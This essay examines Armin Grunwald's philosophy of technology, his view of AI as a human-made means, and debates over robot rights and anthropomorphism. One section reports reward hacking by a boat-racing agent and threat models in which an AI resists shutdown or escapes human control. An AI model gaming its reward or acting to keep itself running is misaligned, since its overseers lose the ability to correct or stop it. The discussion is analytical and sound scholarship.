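# Armin Grunwald's philosophy of technology and the human-machine distinction

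## What Grunwald means by "technology"

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who works in technology assessment, which studies the possible consequences of technology in order to advise parliaments and the public. According to NOVA FCT's *Univ. Cologne*, a profile page at a Lisbon university, he received a diploma in physics in 1983 and a doctorate in theoretical solid-state physics at Cologne in 1987, completed studies in mathematics and philosophy in 1991, and qualified as a university teacher of philosophy at Marburg in 1998. He has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe since 1999 and the office that advises the German parliament on technology since 2002, and he has held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) since 2007. DeGEval's *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*, a one-page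 CV, lists all three posts as current, and KIT's *Prof. Armin Grunwald* page still showed him as a university professor in March 2026. Applications closed that month for a professorship at ITAS whose holder is to continue the institute's policy advice, but KIT's advertisement did not mention Grunwald or say that he was leaving.

Grunwald's arguments about machines, including his claim that AI is a means that people make, start from an account of how people use the word "technology".

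### The many senses of *Technik*

The German word *Technik* covers technology, technique and technical artefacts. A lathe is *Technik*, and so is the way a pianist moves her fingers. In *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion*, the engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl (2010) counts among its senses the set of artificial objects, a particular skill, a particular kind of knowledge, a form of action, and all of humanity's mastery of the world. The economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld had already concluded in 1923 that the word covered four concepts.

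Scholars differ widely on what counts as technology. Friedrich Dessauer, an early philosopher of technology, included only made things and excluded skills because they disappear with the person who has them. Max Weber went to the other extreme, and Ropohl thinks his definition still influences the social sciences. For Weber, the technique of an action is the sum of the means a person uses in it, as opposed to the meaning or purpose at which the action finally aims. Technique is "rational" when people choose their means deliberately, guided by experience and reflection, and most rational when they draw on science. This definition doesn't require a machine, and Weber's own examples include techniques of prayer and erotic technique. He adds that what counts as technique in each case is "fluid".

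The ambiguity does little harm in daily life, but when people make claims about technology in general, it is hard to say what the claims are about. Examples are the claims that technology threatens nature, and that it develops by its own logic and people can only adapt to it (technological determinism).

### The 2005 proposal

Grunwald and Yannick Julliard took up this problem in "Technik als Reflexionsbegriff" ("Technology as a concept of reflection"), published in *Philosophia naturalis* in 2005. The account of the article here is second-hand, based on the passages Ropohl quotes and the longer ones in Florian Tüg's dissertation, *Technik und technisches Artefakt* (2014). Grunwald restated the argument in a chapter of *Technik und Kultur* (2010), which he edited with Gerhard Banse.

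The argument begins with easy cases. In a kitchen, a workshop or an engineering course, people talk about particular devices and procedures, and the setting makes clear what they mean. Someone whose washing machine has stopped can explain the fault to a mechanic without a theory of technology.

Grunwald denies that we can reach the general concept of technology by generalizing from particular techniques, as we go from oak and beech to tree. He argues that what people say about technology in general need not hold for every technique, so "technology" cannot be a heading under which the techniques fall. His example is the supposed hostility of Germans to technology. Even people who believe in this hostility do not conclude that Germans reject technical products. But the example does not prove his point, because general sentences about ordinary classes also tolerate exceptions. "Mosquitoes carry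 malaria" is true although most mosquitoes do not carry it, and "mosquito" still names a class.

His better argument concerns why people talk about technology in general. They want to settle how technology relates to nature, whether anyone can steer its development, or how long a technical civilisation can last, and are seldom trying to get a device to work. Grunwald describes this as a society coming to an understanding of itself. He and Julliard therefore ask what we mean when we talk about technology in general terms, rather than "What is technology?", which they regard as the wrong question. They answer that we single out certain aspects of the particular techniques we already know how to talk about, and use the general word as shorthand for the result. In this sense "technology" is a concept of reflection (*Reflexionsbegriff*), meaning that it names a perspective from which we consider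 things rather than a class of things.

Tüg quotes a passage that distinguishes three levels at which people may consider technology. They may consider general features of technical means, such as the fact that somebody made them. They may consider how means relate to ends and what functions technology has in society. Or they may ask how suitable a means is and where technical knowledge stops being valid. All three levels involve the notion of a means, so the core of the proposal is the means-end scheme, which describes something by the purpose it serves and by who sets that purpose.

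On its own, the scheme would cover almost everything people do on purpose, so the authors add reproducibility. Doing something successfully once does not yet make it technical; one must be able to do it *immer wieder*, again and again. In a 2008 text, Grunwald identified this repeatability as the core of the concept's meaning. In the most compact version of the definition, technology is a concept of reflection "for the degree of situation invariance of means-end relations".

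Grunwald explains this invariance in his chapter in Banse and Grunwald. A technical rule states that a certain kind of action, in a certain kind of starting situation, will regularly lead to a result within a certain range. One tests the rule by restoring the relevant features of the starting situation and repeating the action, and finds the rule's scope by varying those features systematically. The rule is technical because it still holds when the place, the time or the person changes. Engineers' rules are very reliable because engineers can control the starting situation in a laboratory. Rules in public administration are also fairly reliable. Those in economic policy are much less so, because situations never recur exactly and somebody has to judge whether two of them are similar enough. Grunwald suggests "hardness" as a metaphor for these differences between rules.

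On this account, the technical extends well beyond machinery to bureaucracy, military drill, legal procedures and even rites, which brings Grunwald back rather close to Weber's techniques of prayer. In his clearest example, a piano student practising Czerny's studies acts technically by trying to reproduce sequences of notes as exactly as possible. In a concert the same student has to interpret the music, and some brilliant technicians interpret poorly. "Technical" here describes an aspect of the playing rather than a kind of object.

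A hammer inherited from a grandfather can illustrate how the two elements work together, though the example is not Grunwald's. As a tool, the hammer is a means of driving nails. It works today and tomorrow, for the owner and for the neighbour, and if it breaks, another hammer of the same weight will do. As an heirloom, it matters because of its history, and no other hammer can replace it, however well it drives nails. The means-end scheme alone does not separate these two descriptions of the same object, since hanging the hammer on the wall may also serve an end, that of remembering the grandfather. The descriptions differ in whether the means would work equally well in other hands or with another hammer. The definition therefore depends more on reproducibility than on the means-end scheme.

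### Technology as a medium, and Hubig's version

A perspective is useful only if it leaves something out, which is why Grunwald and Julliard reject the view, popular among German theorists around 2000, that technology is a medium in which modern people live. The philosopher Gerhard Gamm, for example, wrote that technology had become something into which nearly everything can be translated. Grunwald and Julliard object in their 2005 article that if the whole of life takes place in technology as a medium, the concept "loses all contour". Ropohl quotes this line and agrees with it. He also complains that the medium theorists mistake information technology for all technology and then struggle to explain cars and washing machines.

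The objection is sound against Gamm's formula but has less force against the philosopher Christoph Hubig (2006), who combines the two ideas that Grunwald and Julliard keep apart. In *Die Kunst des Möglichen I*, Hubig too calls technology a concept of reflection and a perspective. His perspective is availability (*Disponibilität*): we call something technical insofar as it is at our disposal as a means. But he also calls technology a medium, meaning the whole range of possible means. He arrives at this idea by considering cases where a tool fails to produce the intended result. When the result falls short of the aim or surprisingly exceeds it, the difference shows that the situation had properties the user did not control. From many such experiences, people infer a space of possibilities that existed before they acted and has its own structure. Hubig calls this "mediality".

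Hubig's medium therefore still has a discernible boundary, because people notice it where something is not at their disposal. "Medium" may not be a good word for this, though. The two accounts are close on reproducibility. Hubig writes that the aim of technology has always been to secure results and make them repeatable, as well as to achieve them. Grunwald notes in a 2010 footnote that his own idea of reliable rules connects with Hubig's idea of availability.

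### Ropohl's objections

Ropohl attacks Grunwald, Julliard and Hubig together, and his criticism rests on a general view about definitions. He holds that definitions are neither true nor false, only more or less useful, and that they can either specify which class of phenomena a name covers or try to say what the phenomena essentially are. He prefers the first, more modest approach. He thinks that people who look for essences present substantial theories as mere clarification of a concept, and he counts the concept of reflection among the attempts to find essences, although its inventors wanted to get away from them.

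Ropohl argues that one word need not have one underlying meaning. The German *Hahn* means both a tap and a rooster, and nobody looks for a concept that unites them. He sees no more reason to look for one in *Technik*. Somebody who calms the mind by meditation uses a "technique" in a completely different way from somebody who drives a car, and appointing a data protection officer is a different kind of act from designing a washbasin fitting. Ropohl admits that these activities may share a basic human drive to master the world. But he thinks it matters greatly whether people follow that drive through rule-governed behaviour or through material things, and that putting both under one concept only causes irritation.

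The same examples support Ropohl's objection that the means-end scheme is too unspecific. A mental exercise, an organisational arrangement and a car are all means, but only the car is an artificial object. People first make it as an end and later use it as a means. For Ropohl, technical action is distinctive because it involves an artificial object, whether as end or as means. He adds that "means" and "end" are correlative terms that make sense only within a particular action, and that they should not be treated as two separate classes of phenomena.

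He argues that reproducibility suits artefacts much better than skills. Ideally, an appliance does the same thing each time. People often fail to repeat a skill they have learned, and skills that rest on tacit knowledge, which people can use but not explain, can hardly be passed on. He also objects to Hubig's criterion of availability because it includes many things that have nothing to do with artefacts and excludes artefacts that people do not experience as being at their disposal.

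Ropohl's last objection is to the method as a whole. A perspective needs some content, so the concept of reflection cannot be purely formal, though it is attractive because it seems to involve no doctrine about what technology is. The content that Grunwald, Julliard and Hubig supply is familiar. Weber and Gottl-Ottlilienfeld, for example, had already used the means-end scheme to characterise technology itself. Ropohl criticises all such interpretations because they cannot go wrong. Each fits some examples, but none can show that its examples are representative, and counterexamples are always available. He calls the concept of reflection "a speculative crutch" for vindicating confusing ambiguities.

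Ropohl's own definition, which the Association of German Engineers adopted in its guideline on technology assessment, covers useful, artificial, material objects; the human actions and institutions that produce them; and the actions in which people use them. It is wider than Dessauer's, which omits the people who make and use things, and narrower than Weber's, which includes every kind of action and often neglects the artefact. Under Ropohl's definition, driving a car is technology and praying is not, except perhaps praying with a rosary. The data protection officer is an "institutional artefact", a category that belongs to culture, along with works of art, sign systems and bodies of knowledge, but not to technology.

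### How well the 2005 proposal holds up

Ropohl's essay and Grunwald's restatement appear in the same volume, and the contributors had received one another's drafts before they met to discuss them in December 2008. Grunwald's chapter in Banse and Grunwald nevertheless does not reply to Ropohl point by point. In one footnote, Grunwald addresses the complaint, which he traces to a 2002 text by Ropohl, that his concept of technology becomes so unspecific that it coincides with action in general. He answers that technology covers only action that rules have made reliable.

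This answers the complaint as he states it, but not the sharper version of 2010, because meditation routines also follow rules and a good one works repeatedly. Grunwald has to accept that they count as technology, and he seems glad to. The chapter is about the hopes and fears that people attach to "technisation", by which he means growing regularity in human action. He thinks that people feel threatened more by the technical element in social life than by machines and apparatus. A concept limited to artefacts would not cover that fear, though Ropohl's three sets are much more useful for drafting safety rules for washing machines. Since Ropohl himself judges definitions by their usefulness, it is not obvious that he can object to a different definition for a different use.

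The rooster example shows only that a shared name does not guarantee a shared meaning, not that *Technik* is such a case. Finger exercises, welding procedures and office routines all consist of things one can learn and repeat, which suggests that it is not. Tüg adds that different debates often concern the same thing, such as a nuclear power station, and that participants will struggle to understand each other if each debate has its own concept of technology. He also suspects that authors who define the term anew for each context will tend to choose a meaning that suits whatever they want to prove.

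Grunwald can also account for skills, although this reply has to be pieced together from his chapter. He defines technology in terms of a *degree* of invariance, and he names place, time and person as the things that may vary. A violinist's bowing may be stable from one evening to the next but nearly impossible to pass on, which gives it a high degree of invariance over time and a low one across persons. Ropohl's observation about tacit knowledge is therefore compatible with Grunwald's definition. The drawback is that nearly everything becomes technical only to some degree.

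Ropohl is right that essential features come back, since a perspective must have some content. It remains disputed whether it matters that this content now describes a way of looking. Tüg, who in the end sides with neither party, gives the best reason for thinking that it does. A stone becomes a paperweight when somebody puts it on a pile of paper, though nothing in the stone has changed. Anyone who defines technical things by their essence has to explain how the stone acquired a new one. Grunwald and Julliard avoid this problem because they never treated being a means as a property of the stone. Tüg then doubts his own argument. Some philosophers identify a thing's function with the effect for which it was selected, as pumping blood is the function of the heart, and on that theory being a means might be a property after all. The theory may work for hearts and corkscrews, but it is less convincing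 for a stone that somebody is using as a paperweight for the first time.

Tüg also cites an objection by the philosopher Simon Moser, who argued in 1973 that modern technology has become too universal for anyone to understand it as a set of means, and that means and ends have often changed places. This need not trouble Grunwald much, because anyone who says that a means has become an end is still using the means-end scheme.

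Tüg's objections go further than Ropohl's. One is that the proposal cannot account for technical change, because if nothing is technical in itself, one generation of devices cannot be said to succeed another. This seems mistaken, since we can trace the development of telephones by talking about telephones, whose existence Grunwald never denied. The other objection is harder to answer. The computer on a desk is technology in any conversation. Grunwald and Julliard say that we obtain the general concept by reflecting on such clear cases, so they cannot then use the concept to explain why the cases were clear.

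The technical perspective suits a computer much better than a pebble or a friendship, and the natural explanation is that somebody designed the computer to serve ends reliably and repeatedly. This explanation relies on facts about how people made the object and what they use it for, which Ropohl included in his definition. The two accounts need each other more than Ropohl allows. In 2006, Hubig similarly called his own version complementary to Ropohl's general theory of technology, not an alternative to it.

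If "technical" names a perspective, then describing a thing as a means does not rule out other true descriptions of it. The hammer is still an heirloom when its owner drives in a nail. The 2005 concept allows Grunwald to regard anything people make for a purpose as a means, but he needs further premises to say that it is *only* a means.

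## AI as a means that people make

Grunwald made that stronger claim in 2019, in a popular book and in a lecture to about 170 people at the Catholic Academy in Munich. The lecture was published as *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns* ("Digital upgrading of the brain"). Grunwald (2020) begins with what he takes to be common ground, that people have always understood that technology can be nothing more than a means to ends that people set. They want it to make work easier, keep them healthy and transport them, and governments that fund research still justify the spending by such aims.

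Grunwald finds a rival view among futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, some Silicon Valley visionaries and the transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology. They treat a technically perfect civilisation as the goal of history, which turns technology from a means into the end. A new device can still be a means. A chip on the optic nerve that recorded everything a person saw, for example, would raise ethical questions but still serve its wearer. Grunwald objects when people see such devices as the first steps in humanity's retirement, or look forward to machines replacing teachers, judges and politicians. In one story he retells, the German parliament authorises a machine to compute the best possible laws from all of society's data. He thinks people who welcome such a future expect technology to bring the redemption that religions promise.

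Grunwald thinks history counts against promises that technology will bring paradise or redemption. Two centuries of technical progress have brought benefits, but also unintended effects such as climate change and the loss of species. Anyone who promises paradise would have to explain why the next technology will be different, and Grunwald finds no such explanation. He is also unimpressed that computers beat people at chess, because every technology does something better than people do; otherwise nobody would need it. He compares the claim that the future belongs to digital technology because it performs better to the claim that the future belongs to the spade because it digs better than the hand.

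Grunwald also rejects technological determinism and argues that human interests drive technical progress. Public debate often pictures digitalization as a speeding train that nobody can stop or redirect, but he notes that people write every line of code, build the hardware and invent the business models. Most of them work for companies, public institutions or intelligence services, and they follow corporate strategies, political instructions or military considerations.

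This rules out the mysterious force, but people can still lose control of a process made up entirely of human decisions. A company that slows down alone may lose its market to a competitor. Grunwald (2024) describes this pressure himself in *Understanding the Digital Transformation*. He fears that where competition comes first, people may conclude that they can't take time to reflect because somebody else would be faster.

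### Kurzweil and Bostrom

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil welcomes a union of people and machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that each stage of evolution, first biological and then technical, produces tools that speed up the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and expects it to lead by 2045 to a "singularity", a change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. By then, he predicts, people will have merged their brains with machine intelligence. He kept to this forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

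Grunwald is right that Kurzweil's view is deterministic, since Kurzweil's law leaves little for anyone to decide. He is less fair in suggesting that Kurzweil has humanity hand over to machines, because Kurzweil insists that the merged civilisation will still be human, although most of its thinking will no longer be biological.

Kurzweil also considers side effects. He devotes a long chapter to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and proposes defences against engineered viruses and self-replicating machines. He concedes that there is no absolute protection against AI that surpasses us, because a greater intelligence will find a way around a lesser one's precautions. This supports Grunwald's doubts about redemption. But past side effects don't refute the more modest hope that technology will make life better on balance, as most people think antibiotics do despite resistant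 bacteria. Grunwald says he values most of technology's benefits himself.

In the same lecture, Grunwald links the philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with Kurzweil, to a "Great Singularity" in which a superintelligence takes power and people become extras. He adds that this would be a reason for joy on the view he is attacking. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, but his *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly a warning. He argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control, and that people should learn how to prevent this before they build one. He avoids the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations".

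Grunwald acknowledges that many people fear losing control to digital technology, but says his lecture is about the people who look forward to it. That is a legitimate choice, but it leaves the fear unanswered. By 2019 the fear had serious defenders in Germany too. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) had argued that people should take such risks very seriously even if they are unlikely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Handelsblatt (2026) that he once thought dangerous systems were very far off and assumed researchers would find safeguards along the way. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014.

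### When people specify the goal badly

Bostrom and Russell accept that people build AI for their own purposes, but worry about what happens when people state those purposes badly. In "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild" (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a small case from OpenAI. Researchers there trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round, the program scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

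This program was a means in every sense Grunwald requires, because people had made it and set its purpose. It failed them because the score they wrote down differed from the result they wanted. This explanation doesn't attribute any wish or will to the program, so Grunwald cannot dismiss the case as a product of humanising language.

Bostrom's best-known example is the same failure on a larger scale. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. The machine is a means throughout, so "AI is a means" is not an objection to the scenario. This doesn't make the scenario likely. In the boat game the researchers could stop the program and change the reward, so to predict a catastrophe one must also assume that nobody can stop the machine. Russell gives a reason for that assumption in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it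 is switched off, so a robot that plans well enough would act to keep itself running.

Bostrom also considers the proposal to avoid the problem by building a tool instead of an agent. He replies that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions may find one that meets the stated criteria in a way nobody intended, and that a program sophisticated enough to manage its own search may begin to behave like an agent anyway.

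The spade argument doesn't cover this, because a spade doesn't search for solutions. In *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie* ("Technology assessment meets anthropology"), Grunwald (2026) traces the comparison of hand and spade to Ernst Kapp, who in 1877 described tools as external and more powerful copies of human organs. People went from the hand to the spade and then to the excavator. Grunwald adds that calculators, computers and AI do something similar for calculating and problem-solving. But people also rely on problem-solving to supervise their tools. An excavator driver decides where to dig and notices the water pipe. Someone who also hands over the planning is less likely to notice the pipe.

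Grunwald's own work gives him grounds to accept the point about badly specified goals. *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The inferior human"; Grunwald, 2019) takes up the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1979 observation that the great problems of technology come from devices that work smoothly. CFCs cooled refrigerators for decades, as their makers intended, but also damaged the ozone layer. A program that maximises the wrong score fits this pattern well, although, unlike CFCs, it might also act to get round a ban.

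Grunwald's articles of 2024 and 2026 do not discuss such a case, although colleagues at his institute work on the subject. KIT's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* presents an institute project on whether such systems pose an existential risk. In 2024, Reinhard Heil interviewed the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt about AI getting out of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe the existential-risk position as centred on a power-seeking intelligence that takes over critical infrastructure or even humanity as a whole. Bostrom, though, infers the search for power rather than assuming it, because he thinks resources and continued operation would help with almost any goal, including a harmless one.

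### Dependence

In the preface to *Der unterlegene Mensch*, Grunwald calls himself an optimist but says he too worries that people could lose out to their technology. The danger he describes does not require a machine that resists. He illustrates it with Hegel's master and servant. The servant does everything for the master, who forgets how to do what he needs to live. The master comes to depend on the servant, has to look after him, and changes places with him without noticing. Grunwald sees the same reversal in our relation to the internet. We can no longer turn it off without immediately ruining the world economy, so we have to look after it, and he asks whether we have already become its servants.

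The parallel with Hegel's master and servant is only partial. Hegel's servant comes to understand himself through his work, and the internet does not. People who rely on technology do lose skills, as the master does, but the technology can still be a means. A patient with a pacemaker has to look after it and can't do without it, yet the pacemaker is there for the patient's sake. So calling something a means doesn't show that depending on it is harmless.

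Dependence has become more prominent in Grunwald's later work. In slides for a May 2023 talk, *Homo responsibilis?*, Grunwald (2023) notes that the emancipation promised by the Enlightenment is turning into new dependence. A year later he calls the idea that technology serves human ends "only half the truth", because technology also forces people to adapt. Even a spade requires certain movements, which he regards as trivial, but he thinks digital systems can regulate what people do without their noticing. His clearest example is cashless payment, which began as an additional option, became the usual way to pay in some countries, and may become the only way. An internet failure would then stop all purchases. He calls total dependence a latent disruption because nothing has broken yet but a breakdown would do great damage. He thinks societies have probably reached this state with many digital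 infrastructures.

In July 2026 Grunwald still describes people as setting ends and technology as something they have made, and he still rejects determinism. But he now stresses that new technology changes people too, by creating new needs and altering how they live and, in his view, how they understand themselves. This looks like a shift of emphasis more than a change of mind, because he already expressed this worry in 2019. If AI alters what people want, setting the ends protects them less than it seemed to.

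Dependence also matters for the argument about badly specified goals, although Grunwald does not make the connection. Bostrom and Russell have to show that a capable machine would prevent people from switching it off. Grunwald's example suggests that people may be unable to switch a system off even if it does nothing to stop them. Suppose a welfare office automates its payments with a system that has a flawed target, lays off the staff who knew the old procedure, and discovers the flaw five years later. The office can't suspend everyone's payments while it looks for a remedy. This could happen without superintelligence, and it seems much more likely than the paperclip scenario.

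### Who writes the code

Grunwald argued against determinism partly by claiming that people write every line of code. He was more careful in the book, saying that digital technology cannot produce itself, "at least not yet".

The lecture's claim that people write every line of code is now false. AI systems write working programs from instructions in ordinary language, and software companies use them routinely.

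The premise was already incomplete in 2019. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. People write a training program, which adjusts the numbers until the network performs well on the training data. Grunwald mentions in the lecture that digital technology has become able to learn, but he doesn't ask what this means for the claim about code.

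Human interests still drive the process when AI systems write code, much as Grunwald said. An AI system writes a program because somebody wants it, and the companies that use such systems have their own reasons for wanting software sooner. But Grunwald used human authorship to show that people could change course, and that inference is now weaker. Someone who commissions a program knows mainly what they asked for, and so has less idea of what it does than someone who wrote it line by line.

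In the 2023 slides, Grunwald treats responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, in which social context, under which rules and relative to what available knowledge. On this analysis, AI-written code need not change the first four, and a company that releases a program remains answerable for it. But if nobody at the company has understood the code, less knowledge is available, and people keep the responsibility while becoming less able to live up to it. Testing and supervision can restore some of the knowledge, though less of it if the company hands that work to AI as well.

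### Whether AI can be only a means

Grunwald's phrase "nothing more than" a means is in tension with the 2005 concept, because a perspective on a thing allows other true descriptions of it. A guide dog is a means of crossing the road safely, and it is also an animal that can suffer. This tension is an inference from comparing the 2005 concept with the lecture. Grunwald does not discuss it in the lecture or in his 2024 and 2026 articles.

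He could escape it by treating the phrase as a demand that people not subordinate their own ends to the working of a machine. Some of his remarks suggest this reading. Near the end of the lecture, Grunwald calls it decisive that people spread and share the view of technology as a means, which would hardly matter if technology could not be anything else. He also belonged to the working group that drafted the German Ethics Council's March 2023 statement on humans and machines. According to Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he explained that the Council starts from a picture of humanity in which AI remains a means and does not become an end in itself. "We insist that humans continue to have the last word," he said. His reason was automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated recommendations more than human judgement, which could gradually erode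 their autonomy.

If the phrase is read as a demand, it is consistent with the 2005 concept, and AI-written code doesn't refute it. But a demand cannot reassure anyone who expects people not to meet it, and it needs a justification. If an AI system had experiences or interests of its own, it might be wrong to treat it purely as a means, just as it would be wrong to treat the dog that way. Grunwald sees no such problem, because he holds that algorithms and robots run through calculations and do not think, act or decide.

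## Whether machines think, act and decide

Grunwald gives his reasons in *Soziale Roboter* ("Social robots"), a short chapter that ITAS lists as part of the 2022 volume *Von Menschen und Maschinen* ("Of humans and machines") from Hagen University Press. Social robots are built to interact closely with people or animals, unlike the industrial robots that car makers keep behind bars for safety. Grunwald argues that social robots only collect data and evaluate it with algorithms people have given them, although people say these robots think, plan, show emotion, make decisions and care for others.

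Anthropomorphizing machines means describing or treating them as if they had human traits. Grunwald thinks that using human verbs such as "think" and "decide" for a machine turns it into an "as if" subject. Once people talk about a machine as a subject, it seems only consistent to credit it with freedom and responsibility too.

Grunwald does not always avoid these verbs himself. In a press statement that Helmholtz published in English, he says that machines must not "decide human fates" without expert human control, and in July 2026 he writes of people becoming the objects of digitally made decisions. Kehl and Coenen (2016) classify autonomous robots as physical "agents" with perception and behaviour in *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung*, a report published by the parliamentary office he heads. These examples don't refute his view, since people can use such words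 without meaning them literally, but they do suggest that these machines are hard to describe in any other way.

"Calculate" was once a human verb too. Until the middle of the twentieth century a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and Wittgenstein could still ask whether a calculating machine calculates. People began to say that machines calculate without giving those machines rights. The same may be happening to "learn", which in engineering means little more than that a program's results improve with data. So the objection has to be to the cases where a human verb changes how people treat the machine, not to every use of human verbs for machines.

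### Companions and colleagues

Grunwald discusses Pepper, a humanoid robot designed with childlike features. Its manufacturer advertised it as a friendly home companion that seems determined to make everyone smile. Grunwald reads the advertisement as an indirect complaint about people, since praising a companion for always being friendly and available implies that human companions often aren't, because they visit too rarely, lose patience or live too far away.

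Grunwald doesn't oppose all use of such robots. Researchers have tried them with autistic children, who often find a robot more predictable and less threatening than a person, and who may then find it easier to make contact with people. He wants somebody to watch for cases where a lonely person gets a cheap device instead of help. That worry is sensible, but it hardly depends on anthropomorphizing, since a widow who knows that Pepper feels nothing may still be getting a poor substitute for visits.

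In factories the phrase is "colleague robot", which is also the name of a German trade fair. Firms promise that people and robots will cooperate "at eye level", usually without explaining what this means on a shop floor. Grunwald points out that someone has to record which side was responsible for which step, because liability works differently for people and machines. Someone also has to decide who is in charge when the two "disagree", and he adds that it is easy to challenge the obvious answer that it must always be the human. Taken literally, "eye level" would make the robot a person with autonomy and responsibility. Advertisers may not mean this, but Grunwald thinks the phrase still encourages demands for robot rights.

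Grunwald discusses Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot. After it was destroyed in Iraq, the US soldiers who had worked with it held an improvised military funeral and gave it two medals. Grunwald concludes that their esteem had in a certain sense made the robot part of the human community, so they could not simply scrap it. He then imagines a quarrel between a worker and a robot in which the robot falls and breaks a leg. Legally this is property damage, but he suspects that the robot's human colleagues would be less sure whether to call it that or bodily injury.

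The quarrel is invented, and the funeral supports less than Grunwald concludes from it. The researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel for a study she completed in 2013. She found that they felt anger or even sadness when they lost a robot, but they told her clearly that the robots were tools. People can hold a funeral for a thing because it meant something to them, without any of them believing that it had a mind.

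Grunwald takes Boomer's story from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who draw a different conclusion in "Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?" (2020). They argue that there are many criteria for being a good colleague, such as working reliably and getting on with others, and that robots can behave in ways that meet many of them. In their view, we care much less about the inner lives of colleagues than about those of friends and lovers, so a robot that neither thinks nor feels could still be quite a good colleague, although it would make a bad friend.

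Grunwald could accept most of this and still dislike the word "colleague", because a colleague can also refuse an order, join a strike or take the blame for a mistake. Nyholm and Smids can reply that we call people good colleagues even if they never do any of these things, though those people are still able to do them.

### From words to rights

Grunwald fears that describing machines as if they were people could be self-fulfilling. If everyone came to believe that robots deserve rights because they resemble people, legislators could grant those rights even if the resemblance were only simulated. He thinks the boundary between person and thing still holds in philosophy and law but is breaking down in everyday speech and practice.

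This could happen, because legal rights depend on what people recognise. But giving a robot rights would not make it able to think. Parliaments have let companies own property and sue without anyone having to believe that companies have feelings. The law can also treat something as neither a person nor a thing. Since 1990 the German Civil Code has stated that animals are not things, although the rules for things apply to them where no other rule does. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 did the opposite of what Grunwald fears and passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

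The philosopher David Gunkel, whom Grunwald cites on this subject, separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should in *Robot Rights* (2018). He finds defenders for all four combinations. Some hold, for example, that robots could have rights but people should not build such robots. Others think that robots have no inner life but deserve some protection anyway, because people who are cruel to lifelike machines may become crueller to one another.

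Gunkel doubts that we should first establish what a being is and then decide how to treat it. Following Emmanuel Levinas, he holds that moral standing arises from how we respond to others when we encounter them. On this view, Boomer's soldiers need not have made a mistake. He has a point, since we can't inspect anyone else's mind directly, and people have often used tests of reason or feeling to exclude other people. But manufacturers can engineer our response. If a childlike face is enough to make people feel protective, a robot could gain moral standing from a design chosen to increase sales, so Grunwald is right to want some other test.

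Researchers have since used chatbots to study whether words really produce such beliefs. Chatbots are a harder case for Grunwald than he could have expected. He thought robots invited anthropomorphizing partly because people can touch them, unlike abstract objects such as neural networks. Chatbots run on neural networks and have no body, but they use the word "I".

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Allison Chen, Sunnie Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to four groups. Three groups watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. The researchers then asked participants how far they thought language models have mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. People who had seen the companion video credited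 the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did, and a follow-up with 604 people gave the same result.

This is good evidence for Grunwald's claim that how people talk about machines affects what others believe about them, because viewers were randomly assigned to the videos. But the videos differed in more than their verbs, and a belief reported after a short video is very different from a demand for rights.

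In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental states, then gave them a task in which they could revise their choices after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more. Those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to follow it less.

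These correlations don't establish causation, but they count against assuming that people who attribute one human trait to a machine will also attribute the others. They also suggest that the automation bias Grunwald worries about has more to do with thinking a machine is clever than with thinking it is human. Neither experiment can determine whether these beliefs are false.

### The categorial difference

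Grunwald rejects the claims that machines think, act and decide because he sees a categorial difference between humans and machines, a difference in kind that no increase in a machine's performance could remove. Following Kant, he holds that human beings are able, and called, to give themselves laws, while technology is an artefact bound to a purpose. A person can decide that lying is wrong and keep to this even when lying would benefit them, whereas a navigation device calculates the fastest route because somebody set it to do so.

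In this contrast, being able to give oneself laws is a capacity, while being bound to a purpose concerns why somebody made the thing. Some parents have conceived a child partly so that it could donate cells to a sick sibling, and such a child grows up to make its own decisions like any other. A child is not an artefact, so the example doesn't show that a machine could do the same. But it does show that Grunwald needs the further premise that nothing people manufacture for a purpose could ever set purposes of its own.

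Kant does not supply that premise. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he says that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not only humans, so his criterion is reason, not biology. He also thought that nobody can prove freedom from experience, even their own, and that we have to presuppose it when we act. This would make it very hard to show that a machine was free, but also hard to rule freedom out by pointing to the machine's workings, since a physiologist who examined a person would not find freedom either.

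### Whether "it only calculates" settles the matter

Grunwald's more direct argument is that on closer inspection we find only calculation in a machine. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its role in linking input, other mental states and behaviour, can answer that neurons only fire. Each neuron sends a pulse when the combined signals from other neurons are strong enough, and nobody will find a thought by examining one. If people can think even so, then the fact that a machine only calculates does not rule out that it thinks. Functionalists add that very different materials could realise the same mental state, so a mind would not need a biological brain.

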